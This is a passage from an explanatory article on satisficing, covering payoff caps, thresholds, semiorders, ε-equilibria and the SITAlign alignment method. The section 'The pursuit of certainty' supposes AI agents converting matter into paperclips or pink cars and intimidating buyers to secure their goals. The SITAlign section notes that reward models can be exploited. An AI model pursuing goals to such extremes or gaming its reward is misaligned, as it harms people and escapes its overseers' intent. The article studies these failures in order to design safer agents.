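Suppose the agent in the running example has a cap of A = 0.7, and its best offer so far is x, which is below the cap. The next offer falls between x and A with probability A − x, and is then better by half that distance on average. It reaches A with probability 1 − A, and is then better by A − x, since anything above the cap adds nothing. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

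(A − x)²/2 + (1 − A)(A − x)

Setting this equal to the cost of a draw, c, gives a reservation value of 1 − √((1 − A)² + 2c). At c = 0.02 this is about 0.64. An agent holding 0.6 can expect to gain 0.035 and draws again, while an agent holding 0.65 can expect to gain 0.016 and stops.

| Cost per draw | Reservation value without a cap | Reservation value with a cap of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
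| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.684 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.6998 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.7 |

A cost makes further search too expensive, whereas a cap makes it worthless. If draws become free, the agent without a cap goes back to searching forever. The agent with a cap has no reason to continue once it holds 0.7, which takes 3.3 draws on average. (It has no reason to stop either, so it needs a rule for breaking ties.)

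When draws have a cost, the agent with a capped payoff accepts some offers below the cap. At a cost of c = 0.02 per draw, its aspiration level is 0.64, although it would value an offer of 0.7 more.

The step function gives a simpler rule. Until the agent has a satisfactory offer, the next draw has a 0.3 chance of raising its payoff from 0 to 1, whatever it holds. If a draw costs less than 0.3, the agent keeps drawing until it gets at least 0.7, exactly as a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level does. Otherwise it doesn't start. At c = 0.02, an agent holding 0.69 will draw again under the step payoff but not under the cap min(U, A).

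### Capping outcomes or capping the average

When an option has several possible outcomes, the agent can cap each outcome and then take the average, E[min(U, A)], or take the average and then cap it, min(E[U], A), and the two methods can give very different values.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and is content with an expected payoff of 9. A commenter pointed out that the agent would be just as content with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips.

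| Option | Cap each outcome: E[min(U, 9)] | Cap the average: min(E[U], 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 9 |

An agent that caps its average payoff is willing to give up a guaranteed payoff of 9 for a gamble that will almost certainly pay nothing, while an agent that caps the payoff of each outcome would refuse.

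An agent that caps its average payoff also doesn't maximise the expected value of any payoff function. If the cap is 9, the agent values a certain 9 and a certain 10 equally. But if each becomes a gamble with an even chance of getting 8 instead, the agent prefers the gamble with the 10, which averages 9, to the gamble with the 9, which averages 8.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't allow indifference to become a preference in this way. An agent that caps each outcome, however, is an ordinary maximiser with a flat-topped payoff function, which is why some writers deny that it satisfices.

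In a 1953 draft of his paper for the RAND Corporation, Simon listed several ways to apply a threshold k. A rule could require every possible outcome to reach k, the expected payoff to reach k, or the probability of falling short of k to stay below a small limit. With k = 9, all three options in the table satisfy the rule about expected payoff, but only the certain 9 satisfies the rule about every outcome. The 0.9 chance of 10 also satisfies the rule about probability if the agent tolerates a 10% chance of falling short. The published paper kept only the requirement on every outcome.

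One drawback of capping each outcome at nine paperclips is that the agent prefers a certain nine to a 99.9% chance of a million, which it values at only 8.991. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory timid if, beyond some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Theories in which a large enough prize can always compensate are reckless, and end up preferring a tiny chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. Capping each outcome is timid, which seems harmless for someone who needs nine paperclips, but much less so if the payoff is the number of lives saved.

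### The pursuit of certainty

An agent that caps each outcome's payoff at A has no reason to seek more than A, but it may have a reason to make getting A more certain. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on AI agents that don't pursue their goals to extremes, describes an agent whose payoff is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink. In *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*, Armstrong describes a similar agent whose payoff stops rising at ten paperclips. As long as it has any doubt that it has made ten, it can raise its expected payoff by making more or by building devices to count them.

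The running example shows how much difference a cost makes. Suppose each buyer has a 1% chance of backing out, independently of the others, and the agent has a step payoff at 0.7. It can hold several offers and turn to another if one falls through. With one satisfactory offer it fails 1% of the time, and with two it fails 0.01% of the time. The agent stops when the next draw is expected to add less than it costs:

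| Cost per draw | Satisfactory offers held at the end | Average number of draws | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻¹² | 6 | 20 | 1 in a trillion |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | Approaches 0 |

Even a tiny penalty per offer ends the search quickly here, because each extra offer divides the remaining doubt by 100. Other doubts may shrink much more slowly. If checking its paperclips n times leaves an agent with a doubt of 1/(n + 1), it will make about a thousand checks when the penalty per check is 10⁻⁶, and about a million when it is 10⁻¹².

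A cost also restrains only the activities it applies to. If the agent pays for draws but not for intimidation, it can gain by threatening buyers so that none backs out. Kinniment, in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, considers a penalty on thinking. The agent's internal workings are part of the world, so its payoff function can in principle refer to them. The penalty would push the agent towards less extreme strategies, but Kinniment notes that it is difficult to specify in practice.

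Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent round off small probabilities. If it treated any doubt below 0.1% as zero, it would stop with two satisfactory offers, whatever a draw cost. Arbital discusses a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success, which amounts to Simon's limit on the chance of falling short. One satisfactory offer would then be enough, but the rule doesn't require the agent to stop there, because it also accepts a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success.

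The cap makes the agent less willing to take dangerous gambles. If the agent already holds three satisfactory offers, it fails one time in a million, so it would refuse a drastic plan that fails one time in a thousand. An agent without a cap might accept the same plan for a large enough payoff.

### Attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent with A = 0.7 can take a gamble between 0.5 and 0.9, or receive the gamble's average for certain:

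| Chance of 0.9 | Average | Step payoff: gamble | Step payoff: certain average | Cap: gamble | Cap: certain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

With the cap, the agent prefers the certain amount in both cases, because outcomes below 0.7 lower its payoff in full but outcomes above 0.7 add nothing. With the step payoff, it gambles when the average is below 0.7 and takes the certain amount when the average is at least 0.7. It would even give up a certain 0.69 for a 1% chance of 0.7.

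In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) study such reversals for payoff functions that always rise with money. An agent with "failure avoidance" will gamble to escape failure even if it would only just succeed. An agent with "success attachment" will gamble to avoid failure even if it would only just fail. In both cases the agent seeks risk when success is unlikely and avoids it when success is likely. Alaoui and Penta prove that an agent can have both attitudes at the same threshold only if its payoff jumps there. Without a jump, failure avoidance requires the payoff to be steeper just below the threshold than just above it, and success attachment requires the opposite.

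Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, combine a jump with an ordinary payoff function, v. They value an option at

Σ pᵢv(xᵢ) + μ⁺P⁺ − μ⁻P⁻

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of ending above and below the aspiration level, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the weights the agent gives them. This is equivalent to an expected payoff that jumps by μ⁺ + μ⁻ at the aspiration level. Unlike Simon's seller with a two-valued payoff, an agent of this kind still prefers $25,000 to $16,000.

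The jump in payoff makes the stopping point less sensitive to the cost of a draw. In the running example, suppose v(x) = x and the payoff jumps by 0.2 at 0.7. If a draw costs 0.02, the agent holds out for 0.8, just as it would without the jump. But if the cost rises from 0.045 to 0.105, the agent holds out for 0.7 throughout, while an agent without the jump lowers its level from 0.7 to 0.54.

The evidence that people's payoffs jump is mixed. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, gave 141 students a choice between two gambles, each with four equally likely results in euros:

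| | Results | Average | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer losses | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | 2.13 | 25% |
| More losses | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | 3.63 | 75% |

If v is money, a jump of more than €3 at zero makes the gamble with fewer losses more attractive. Across several such tasks, Zeisberger found that participants tended to favour options with a lower chance of loss, even when these were worse by standard measures. However, in *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) ran two experiments and found no support for an aspiration level at zero, with either simple or complex gambles. People may also have thresholds elsewhere. Alaoui and Penta cite suggestive evidence of jumps from a study of marathon running.

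### Minimums for several criteria

Simon extended the two-valued payoff to agents with several goals. An outcome has a list of payoffs, V₁, V₂ and so on, and is satisfactory if every Vᵢ reaches its minimum kᵢ. The payoffs can represent one person's separate goals or the interests of different members of a group. They can also represent what one option would yield in different circumstances, in which case the minimum is a guaranteed payoff.

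The agent can reduce these minimums to a single test by checking that the smallest margin Vᵢ − kᵢ isn't negative. The margins can be in different units because only their signs matter.

Minimums can also lead to choices that a weighted sum would not. The three jobs from earlier pay £40,000 with three days at home, £45,000 with two, and £50,000 with one. If a person adds a fixed value for each day at home to the salary, the £50,000 job is best when a day is worth less than £5,000, and the £40,000 job is best when it is worth more. No value makes the £45,000 job the only best choice. But a person who wants the highest salary with at least two days at home will choose it.

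### SITAlign

SITAlign applies this combination of one goal to maximise and minimums for the rest to language models. A team from three American universities introduced it in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025). Developers often use separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. SITAlign maximises one score and sets thresholds for the others. It doesn't retrain the language model, but intervenes each time the model is about to write a token:

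1. Take ten candidates for the next token from the original model.
2. For each candidate, let a model complete the answer, and use the completed answers to estimate the score on each criterion.
3. Calculate a weight λᵢ for each threshold. The weight is zero if the threshold makes no difference to the choice.
4. Choose the next token, z, at random, with probabilities proportional to

π₀(z) × exp[(Q₁(z) + Σ λᵢQᵢ(z))/β₁]

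Here π₀(z) is the token's probability under the original model, Q₁ is the estimated main score, and the other Qᵢ are the estimated scores with thresholds. A larger β₁ keeps the output closer to the original model's. The formula has the same form as Ortega and Braun's rule for costly deliberation, with the original model as the default. Calculating the exact weights for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation.

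The thresholds therefore still operate through a weighted sum, but the weights change with the prompt and as the answer develops.

Each threshold applies to an expected score, so an individual answer can fall below it. Suppose the next token decides between an answer that is helpful but harmful and one that is harmless but useless. The original model is equally likely to give either, each quality scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, and β₁ is 1. With helpfulness as the main score and no threshold, the harmful answer has a probability of 73%. Meeting a threshold of 0.9 for expected harmlessness requires a weight of about 3.2 on harmlessness, and the harmful answer still has a probability of 10%. SITAlign therefore resembles Simon's rule about expected payoff, rather than his rule that every outcome must be satisfactory.

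To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the team generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the team set the threshold at −12.

SITAlign's theoretical guarantee applies to a combined measure: the main score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model, plus the weighted margin by which the output exceeds each threshold. With the right weights, SITAlign falls only slightly short of the ideal policy on this measure, as long as the ideal policy stays close to the original model. Approximating the weights adds a further shortfall, and the limit on that shortfall grows with the size of the weights and thresholds. Because a high main score can compensate for a missed threshold in this sum, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the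 output meets the thresholds, even on average.

The team tested SITAlign on three pairs of criteria: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a baseline model, and the team set the thresholds so that SITAlign would win or tie half the time on the second criterion. On the main criterion, SITAlign won or tied more often than MOD, a leading method based on weighted sums. The margin for helpfulness was 22.3% in the test with harmlessness and about 10% in the test with humour.

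But MOD did better on the second criterion, so part of SITAlign's advantage may come from giving that criterion less importance. A fairer comparison would adjust MOD's weights until the two methods were equal on the second criterion. As SITAlign's thresholds rose, scores on the second criterion improved slightly and then levelled off, while scores on the main one got worse. This supports the idea that increasing harmlessness or humour beyond some level brings little benefit.

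SITAlign satisfices only on the criteria that have thresholds and maximises its main score without a cap. Simon's scheme, by contrast, requires a minimum for every goal and maximises nothing. A model that maximises an uncapped score may exploit flaws in the reward model, and the paper leaves open whether thresholds on the other criteria would help prevent this.

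## Ignoring small differences: indifference thresholds

A payoff cap stays at one level whatever options the agent turns out to have. An indifference threshold, ε, applies to the differences between options instead. An agent that ε-optimises accepts any option x whose payoff is within ε of the best payoff it could get, U\*:

U(x) ≥ U\* − ε

This amounts to satisficing with an aspiration level of U\* − ε. In the running example no offer can exceed 1, so ε = 0.1 gives a level of 0.9. Unlike a fixed aspiration level, this one changes with the options. If the only dealer makes offers between 0 and 0.7, it drops to 0.6.

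### Getting close to an unknown best

An agent rarely knows U\* before it has found the best option, but it can use an upper bound instead. If no option can be worth more than B, then any option worth at least B − ε is within ε of the best.

In the knapsack example with three items, the best packing is worth 18, and the agent can quickly show that no packing is worth more than B = 19.2. With ε = 2, it can accept the packing worth 18, since anything worth at least 17.2 is close enough. With ε = 1, the threshold is 18.2, so the agent can't accept the packing yet, even though it is the best one. It needs a tighter bound. Every packing is worth a whole number, so the agent can lower B to 19 and accept the packing worth 18.

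Approximation algorithms guarantee an answer within a known distance of the best. One for the knapsack problem ignores small differences in value between items. Suppose an agent has 60 items, each of which fits in the bag on its own, and the most valuable is worth 1,000,000. The agent will accept a packing worth up to ε = 10,000 less than the best. It divides each value by 166 and drops the remainder. No item is now worth more than about 6,000 units, so a table with a row for each item and a column for each possible total value solves the rounded problem in about 22 million steps, however many digits the weights have. Rounding loses less than 166 of value per item, or less than 9,960 for a whole packing, so the agent's packing is within ε of the best.

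An agent can't ε-optimise without some bound on how good an offer could be. If it knows nothing about where its offers come from, the next one could be far better, even after a long run of poor ones.

### Semiorders

An agent with an indifference threshold of 1 has no preference between options worth 10 and 9.4, or between options worth 9.4 and 8.8, because each pair differs by only 0.6. But it prefers the option worth 10 to the one worth 8.8, because they differ by 1.2.

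Standard theory doesn't allow an agent to ignore small differences in this way, because it assumes that indifference is transitive. An agent that is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must also be indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't discriminate perfectly between payoffs. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, recounts Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. The drinker is indifferent between any cup and the next, but prefers the first cup to the final one.

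Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. They satisfy three conditions:

- No option beats itself.
- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If w beats x and x beats y, then any other option z either loses to w or beats y.

The third condition holds because w must be more than two thresholds above y, so z can't be within one threshold of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved the converse for any finite set of options. If an agent's preferences meet the three conditions, there is a payoff function and a positive threshold such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x's payoff exceeds y's by more than the threshold.

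The payoff function can't represent these preferences without the threshold. The two ties would require it to give all three options in the example the same number, but it would also have to give the first a higher number than the last. An agent with a capped payoff never has this problem, because all options above its cap tie with one another.

Preferences like these still rule some behaviour out. Dziewulski (2022), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, proves that a person's choices fit approximate maximisation exactly when the strict preferences they directly reveal never form a cycle. Taking the 9.4 when the 10 was on offer therefore doesn't by itself show a mistake.

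Whether such an agent satisfices is less clear. Suzuki calls maximising with a threshold "a typical example of a satisficing behavior". The logician Robert van Rooij (2011), in *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, supports that view by deriving semiorders from judgements of what is good. His agent sorts the available options into good, bad and neither. It prefers one option to another if, when it considers just those two, it finds the first good and the second bad. If the sorting stays consistent in four ways as the set of options changes, these preferences form a semiorder. If the agent must also call every option either good or bad, they form an ordinary ranking with transitive ties.

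But in this theory, whether an option is "good" depends on the alternatives, and van Rooij calls a fixed standard "rather uninteresting". Simon's house seller, who wants $15,000 regardless of what else is on offer, has a fixed standard. The threshold agent is a satisficer only in a looser sense, because its aspiration level changes with the best available option.

### Led downwards one step at a time

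The agent has no objection to swapping an option worth 10 for one worth 9.4, and then swapping that for one worth 8.8. After ten swaps of this size, it holds an option worth 4, even though it never regarded a new option as worse than the one it gave up.

Someone could also exploit the agent repeatedly. Once it has come down from 10 to 8.8, it will pay 0.1 to get the first option back, because 9.9 beats 8.8 by more than 1. It then has the first option again but is 0.1 poorer, and the cycle can repeat.

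The agent could refuse every swap that it doesn't positively prefer. This stops the exploitation, but it also keeps the agent from making small improvements. An agent at 8.8 would turn down 9.4, even if 9.4 were the only route to 10. Refusing swaps also doesn't protect the agent from a decline that happens without its consent. For example, if a landlord lets a flat get worse by 0.6 a year, a tenant who only compares this year with last year never has a reason to complain.

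A better defence is to compare each option with the best one seen so far. An agent that has held an option worth 10 refuses anything below 9, so it can accept the 9.4 but not the 8.8. It can't end up more than one threshold below its best, however many swaps it makes. But the agent has to remember its best option accurately, and that option may no longer be available. A house seller who once turned down an offer of 10, and now gets nothing above 8.8, would never sell. If the agent instead compares options only with the best one still available, the defence fails against anyone who withdraws each option once the agent gives it up. The rule is therefore safest when the agent is deciding whether to give up something it has, and can be harmful when it has nothing and is deciding whether to accept an offer.

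Alternatively, the agent can fix a reference point in advance and refuse to go below, say, 9. This needs no memory of past options, and one lucky offer can't raise the reference point out of reach. But it is an ordinary aspiration level and rules out only the options below it, so an agent that starts at 15 can still slide to 9 in steps of 0.6. If the agent moves the reference point from time to time, part of the original problem returns, because the agent can lose up to one threshold between reviews.

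If the agent just can't perceive small differences, it can also work out which of two options is better by comparing both with a third. It can't tell 10 from 9.4 directly, but 10 is noticeably better than 8.8 and 9.4 isn't, so 10 must be better than 9.4. Luce's coffee drinker could in principle rank most of the 401 cups this way, although real tasters are inconsistent near the limit of what they can detect and would need many repeated comparisons.

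### The running example with a threshold

Let the agent in the running example count an improvement in full if it is larger than ε, and otherwise count it as nothing. If its best offer so far is x, the next draw matters only if it exceeds x + ε, and the expected counted gain is

((1 − x)² − ε²)/2

Setting this equal to the cost of a draw, c, gives a stopping level of 1 − √(2c + ε²). With ε = 0.1:

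| Cost per draw | Stopping level without a threshold | Stopping level with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.8995 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.9 |

The threshold has little effect when the cost per draw is high, because the cost already makes small improvements not worth seeking. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold becomes the main reason to stop, and the agent stops at 0.9 instead of searching forever. If small improvements do have their full value, ignoring them lowers the average net payoff by about 0.001 at a cost of 0.02 per draw, and by about 0.04 at a cost of 0.00005.

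This rule looks one draw ahead, which was enough when the agent valued every improvement. With a threshold, it may not be enough, because the value of an offer now depends on what the agent compares it with. When each draw costs 0.02, an agent holding 0.72 draws again because it expects a counted gain of 0.034. It gets 0.78, an improvement too small to count. If it now measures gains from 0.78, the next draw is worth 0.019, which is less than the cost, so it stops. If it still measures from 0.72, the next draw is still worth 0.034, so it should continue. The one-step rule resets the starting point after every draw, so it can stop a search that the agent would have wanted to continue when it began.

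The rule does even worse when improvements come in small steps. If each step improves a program's answer by 0.06 and carries a penalty of 0.01, the program never takes one, even though two steps together would gain 0.12 for a penalty of 0.02.

### Where a threshold comes from

An agent may ignore the difference between 10 and 9.4 because it can't perceive it, because it won't pay to secure it, or because it doesn't care about it. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases. A free and clearly labelled choice between the two helps to separate them:

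| Reason for ignoring the difference | Free, labelled choice | What would shrink the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Can't perceive it | Takes the 10 | Better measurement |
| Won't pay for it | Takes the 10 | Cheaper search or switching |
| Doesn't care about it | Takes either | A change in what the agent values |

An agent that chooses the worse of two options is still worse off, even if it can't perceive the difference between them. The smallest difference people can notice tends to grow in proportion to the quantity being judged, so a single fixed threshold ε describes perception only over a narrow range.

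An agent that declines a small gain because the gain is less than the cost of getting it is an ordinary maximiser whose payoff includes that cost. At least when the cost is one of switching, a series of swaps can't lead the agent to a worse option. It would refuse to swap an option worth 10 for one worth 9.4, since the swap would leave it worse off even before the switching cost is subtracted.

Not caring about small differences is the hardest possibility to make sense of. If 10 and 9.4 are equally good, and 9.4 and 8.8 are equally good, then 10 and 8.8 ought to be equally good too, yet the agent prefers 10. It could avoid the contradiction by rounding payoffs to the nearest whole number, but then it would care about some tiny differences, such as the one between 9.49 and 9.51. Dziewulski also mentions that the options may have no common measure. Someone torn between two very different jobs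 may stay torn when one offers another £100 a year, yet care a great deal which job they get.

### ε-equilibrium

In a game, a player's best possible payoff depends on what the others do. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. When ε = 0, it is a Nash equilibrium.

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) applied the idea to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and know when their industry will end. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

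A prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds shows how this works. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Both players cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. A player facing this strategy can expect the following totals:

| First defection | Total payoff | Gain over cooperating throughout | Gain per round |
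|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 100 | 302 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Round 99 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 98 | 298 | −2 | −0.02 |
| Round 1 | 104 | −196 | −1.96 |

The best deviation gains 2 in total, or 0.02 a round. If the players ignore average gains of up to 0.02, cooperation in all 100 rounds is an ε-equilibrium. Unlike the small automata that cooperated in the earlier example, these players can count the rounds, but the gain from defecting in the last one is too small for them to act on.

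Any positive ε supports cooperation if the game is long enough, because ε applies to the average gain per round. The total gain is always 2, so the average over 1,000 rounds is only 0.002. If ε applied to the total instead, it would have to be at least 2 however long the game was.

The result also depends on when the player calculates the gain. In round 100, the choice is between 3 and 5, which is not a small difference. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore propose a stricter test, in which a player judges each deviation at the moment it would happen. In their version of the dilemma, defecting in the last round gains 1, and players discount later payoffs. At a discount of 5% a round, that gain is worth only about 0.006 from 100 rounds away, so a player who judges from the start can ignore it, but one who judges in the last round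 can't if ε is below 1. Both players then defect in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round.

Radner had considered an intermediate case, in which players judge each choice when they make it but average the payoff over the rounds still to come. This allows cooperation for part of the game. With ε = 0.1 in the 100-round example, the players can cooperate up to round 81 and defect in the last 19. A player who defects early, in round 81, gains 2 over the 20 remaining rounds, or exactly 0.1 a round. From round 82, the same gain is averaged over fewer rounds and exceeds 0.1, so it is too large to ignore.

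Mailath and colleagues' test can be too strict when the stakes grow. In another of their games, two players watch a surplus that grows as fast as they discount it, and either can end the game by taking it. If both take in the same period, they split the surplus after paying a cost of 1, which gives each player 0.5 in the first period. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting to take together in period 50 would be worth 0.997 to each at the start. A player could gain 0.45, valued at the time rather than at the start, by taking one period early, so for any smaller ε the only equilibrium without randomising is to take immediately. But by then the payoff at stake is about 175, and 0.45 is roughly a quarter of one per cent of it. Players who notice differences in proportion to the amounts involved might well wait.

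The reason for the threshold therefore affects how believable the cooperation is. Failing to perceive a gain can't explain why a player takes 3 instead of 5 in round 100. Avoiding effort could be the reason if players choose a strategy at the start and the effort of planning or carrying out a cleverer one would outweigh a gain of 0.02 a round. Mailath and colleagues also describe a use for ε that doesn't depend on the players' attitudes. An analyst who has measured the payoffs slightly wrong can look for ε-equilibria to avoid missing an equilibrium of the real game.

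### Satisficing equilibrium

*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) relaxes Nash equilibrium by rank instead of payoff. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player i uses one of its top kᵢ actions, given what the others are doing. If every k is 1, each player uses its best action, and the result is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. If every k is 2, each player uses its best or second-best action.

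Players might end up with such actions because they examine only some of their options. A player that evaluates nine of its ten actions and picks the best is sure to get one of its top two, since it can have missed at most one better action, but it saves only one evaluation. If it evaluates only five, chosen at random, it gets one of its top two 78% of the time and is guaranteed only one of its top six.

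Rank and payoff can conflict. In the 11–20 game, devised by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because each player does best by asking for one shekel less than the other, or for 20 if the other asks for 11.

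With k = 2, the satisficing equilibria are the pairs (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). When both players ask for 20, each could do better only by asking for 19, which would bring 39 shekels instead of 20. An ε-optimiser would therefore need a threshold of 19 to keep asking for 20. The ε-equilibria first appear at ε = 8, and until ε reaches 18 they consist of low requests, such as 11 against 12. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment people mostly made high requests, which fits satisficing equilibrium with k up to 4. Several theories in which players randomise also fit the results, so the experiment is stronger evidence against ε-equilibrium than for satisficing equilibrium.

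Giving up 19 shekels out of 39 is not ignoring a small difference either. A rule based on rank doesn't account for how much the player loses, and it also depends on how finely someone divides the options. A seller's second-best price may be a pound away from the best if prices are in whole pounds, and a penny away if they are in pence. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has only two actions, so k = 2 permits both.

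Pradelski and Tarbush's main results are about when these equilibria exist. Raising any player's k can add equilibria but never removes one. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium of this kind at k = 1, but at k = 2 every draw is an equilibrium, because each player has only one better move. With two players and ten actions each, some games have no satisficing equilibrium even at k = 5, but every game has one at k = 6.

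Such games are rare when there are many players. If each player's preferences are drawn at random, the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the number of players, and about 37% of large games have none. If any one of the n players may use its second-best action while the rest use their best, the expected number rises to n + 1, and the share of games with none shrinks exponentially as n grows. If only one particular player may use its second-best action, about 14% of large games still have no equilibrium.

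Real games aren't drawn at random, so Pradelski and Tarbush also show that an equilibrium always exists in games where the players' rankings nearly agree with a single common ordering of the outcomes. For example, if firms choose between production processes and all prefer the ones that use less congested inputs, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. If each firm also likes to share a process with a particular competitor when congestion is equal, the pure equilibrium may disappear, but an equilibrium with k = 2 for every firm remains.

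Players can reach an equilibrium without calculating it. In Pradelski and Tarbush's model, each player occasionally switches to one of its top k responses to what the others are doing, but keeps its action if nothing has changed since its last turn. When k is at least 2 for every player, this process settles into a satisficing equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of games with many players.

A theory that permits more equilibria risks predicting too little. In a random game with 50 players and ten actions each, nobody uses their worst action in only about 0.5% of outcomes on average, so even the loosest version of the theory rules out nearly all outcomes. With two players the figure is 81%, and the theory predicts much only if k, the number of top-ranked actions each player may use, is small. At k = 2, it allows about 4% of outcomes.

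Pradelski and Tarbush give a fast procedure for finding the smallest k that fits a set of observed choices. They know of no suitable data, because the games in existing experimental collections offer too few actions. Nobody has yet measured whether k rises as games become more complex. It should rise if players settle for a good-enough action because finding the best one is hard.

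## Whether it can be rational to choose less than the best

An agent that subtracts search costs or caps its payoff may pass up a better offer, but it still maximises its modified payoff. This suggests that satisficing is just maximising under another description. Some philosophers disagree and hold that an agent can rationally take an option it knows to be worse, even when taking the better one has no drawback.

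### Whether satisficing is maximising redescribed

A short argument seems to turn every satisficer into a maximiser:

1. A satisficer's standard divides its options into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. Let f be a function that gives every acceptable option 1 and every other option 0. (Mathematicians call this an indicator function.)
3. A satisficer takes an acceptable option, so nothing it could have taken has a higher value of f.
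4. An agent that always takes an option with the highest value of some function is a maximiser.

The first two steps work well if the aspiration level is fixed. If a house seller accepts any price of at least $15,000, one function f fits all the seller's choices. If the level changes, f must change too. An agent that accepts anything within 0.1 of the best possible offer will accept 0.65 from a dealer whose best possible offer is 0.7, but not from one whose best is 1. The offer's value is then 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

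The third step assumes that something acceptable is available. If nothing is, every option has a value of 0, so f gives the agent no reason to prefer 0.79 to 0.01. A satisficer that gradually lowers its level will take the 0.79.

The last step is the most doubtful. The function f represents only which options the agent would take, not how much it values their outcomes, and the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. If f measured what the house seller cares about, the seller would give up a certain $14,900 for a 1% chance of $15,000. The redescription is correct for a seller who accepts such gambles, because f is then the seller's payoff function. If the seller refuses them, f describes only the seller's choices between certain prices.

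The claim also becomes empty if f can change with the options, because every agent then counts as a maximiser, whatever it does. Imagine a diner who always orders the middle-priced wine, choosing the £20 bottle from a list priced at £10, £20 and £30, and the £30 bottle from a list priced at £20, £30 and £40. No single function fits both choices, because it would have to give the £20 bottle both a higher and a lower value than the £30 bottle. But a function that changes with the list can give 1 to the middle bottle and 0 to the others, which makes the diner a maximiser. If f has to stay the same, the claim excludes some agents, including the diner and the agent with an indifference threshold.

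The argument correctly describes how a satisficer with a fixed level chooses between outcomes that are certain. It doesn't show that those choices are rational, because the same construction works for a seller who accepts only prices *below* $15,000.

A more informative redescription adds the other things the agent wants. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum imagines buying a decent pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, and that one of them very probably has a nicer and cheaper pair. Tenenbaum keeps the shoes he bought, which seems perfectly sensible. A maximiser can explain this by saying that more shopping would mean missing coffee with a friend and dealing with more sales clerks. Unlike the indicator function, this explanation could turn out to be wrong, since it implies that he would take the nicer pair if he could get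 it without those sacrifices.

The remaining difficulty for maximisers is that it seems equally rational to accept a good price for a house, hold out for slightly more, or hold out for more still, yet the seller is unlikely to value these plans exactly equally. Tenenbaum thinks maximisers can deal with this too, because a rule of thumb worth using may not distinguish between the plans, and the seller may have no precise trade-off between profit and convenience.

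### Two reasons for taking less

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have often been talking about different agents. To set ignorance aside, he considers only agents that know exactly what their options are and how they rank. Such an agent might knowingly take a worse option in either of two ways:

- In motivated submaximisation, the agent aims at as much of some good as it can get, but accepts less because of a competing reason. For example, it could do more good overall by violating someone's rights, and declines to.
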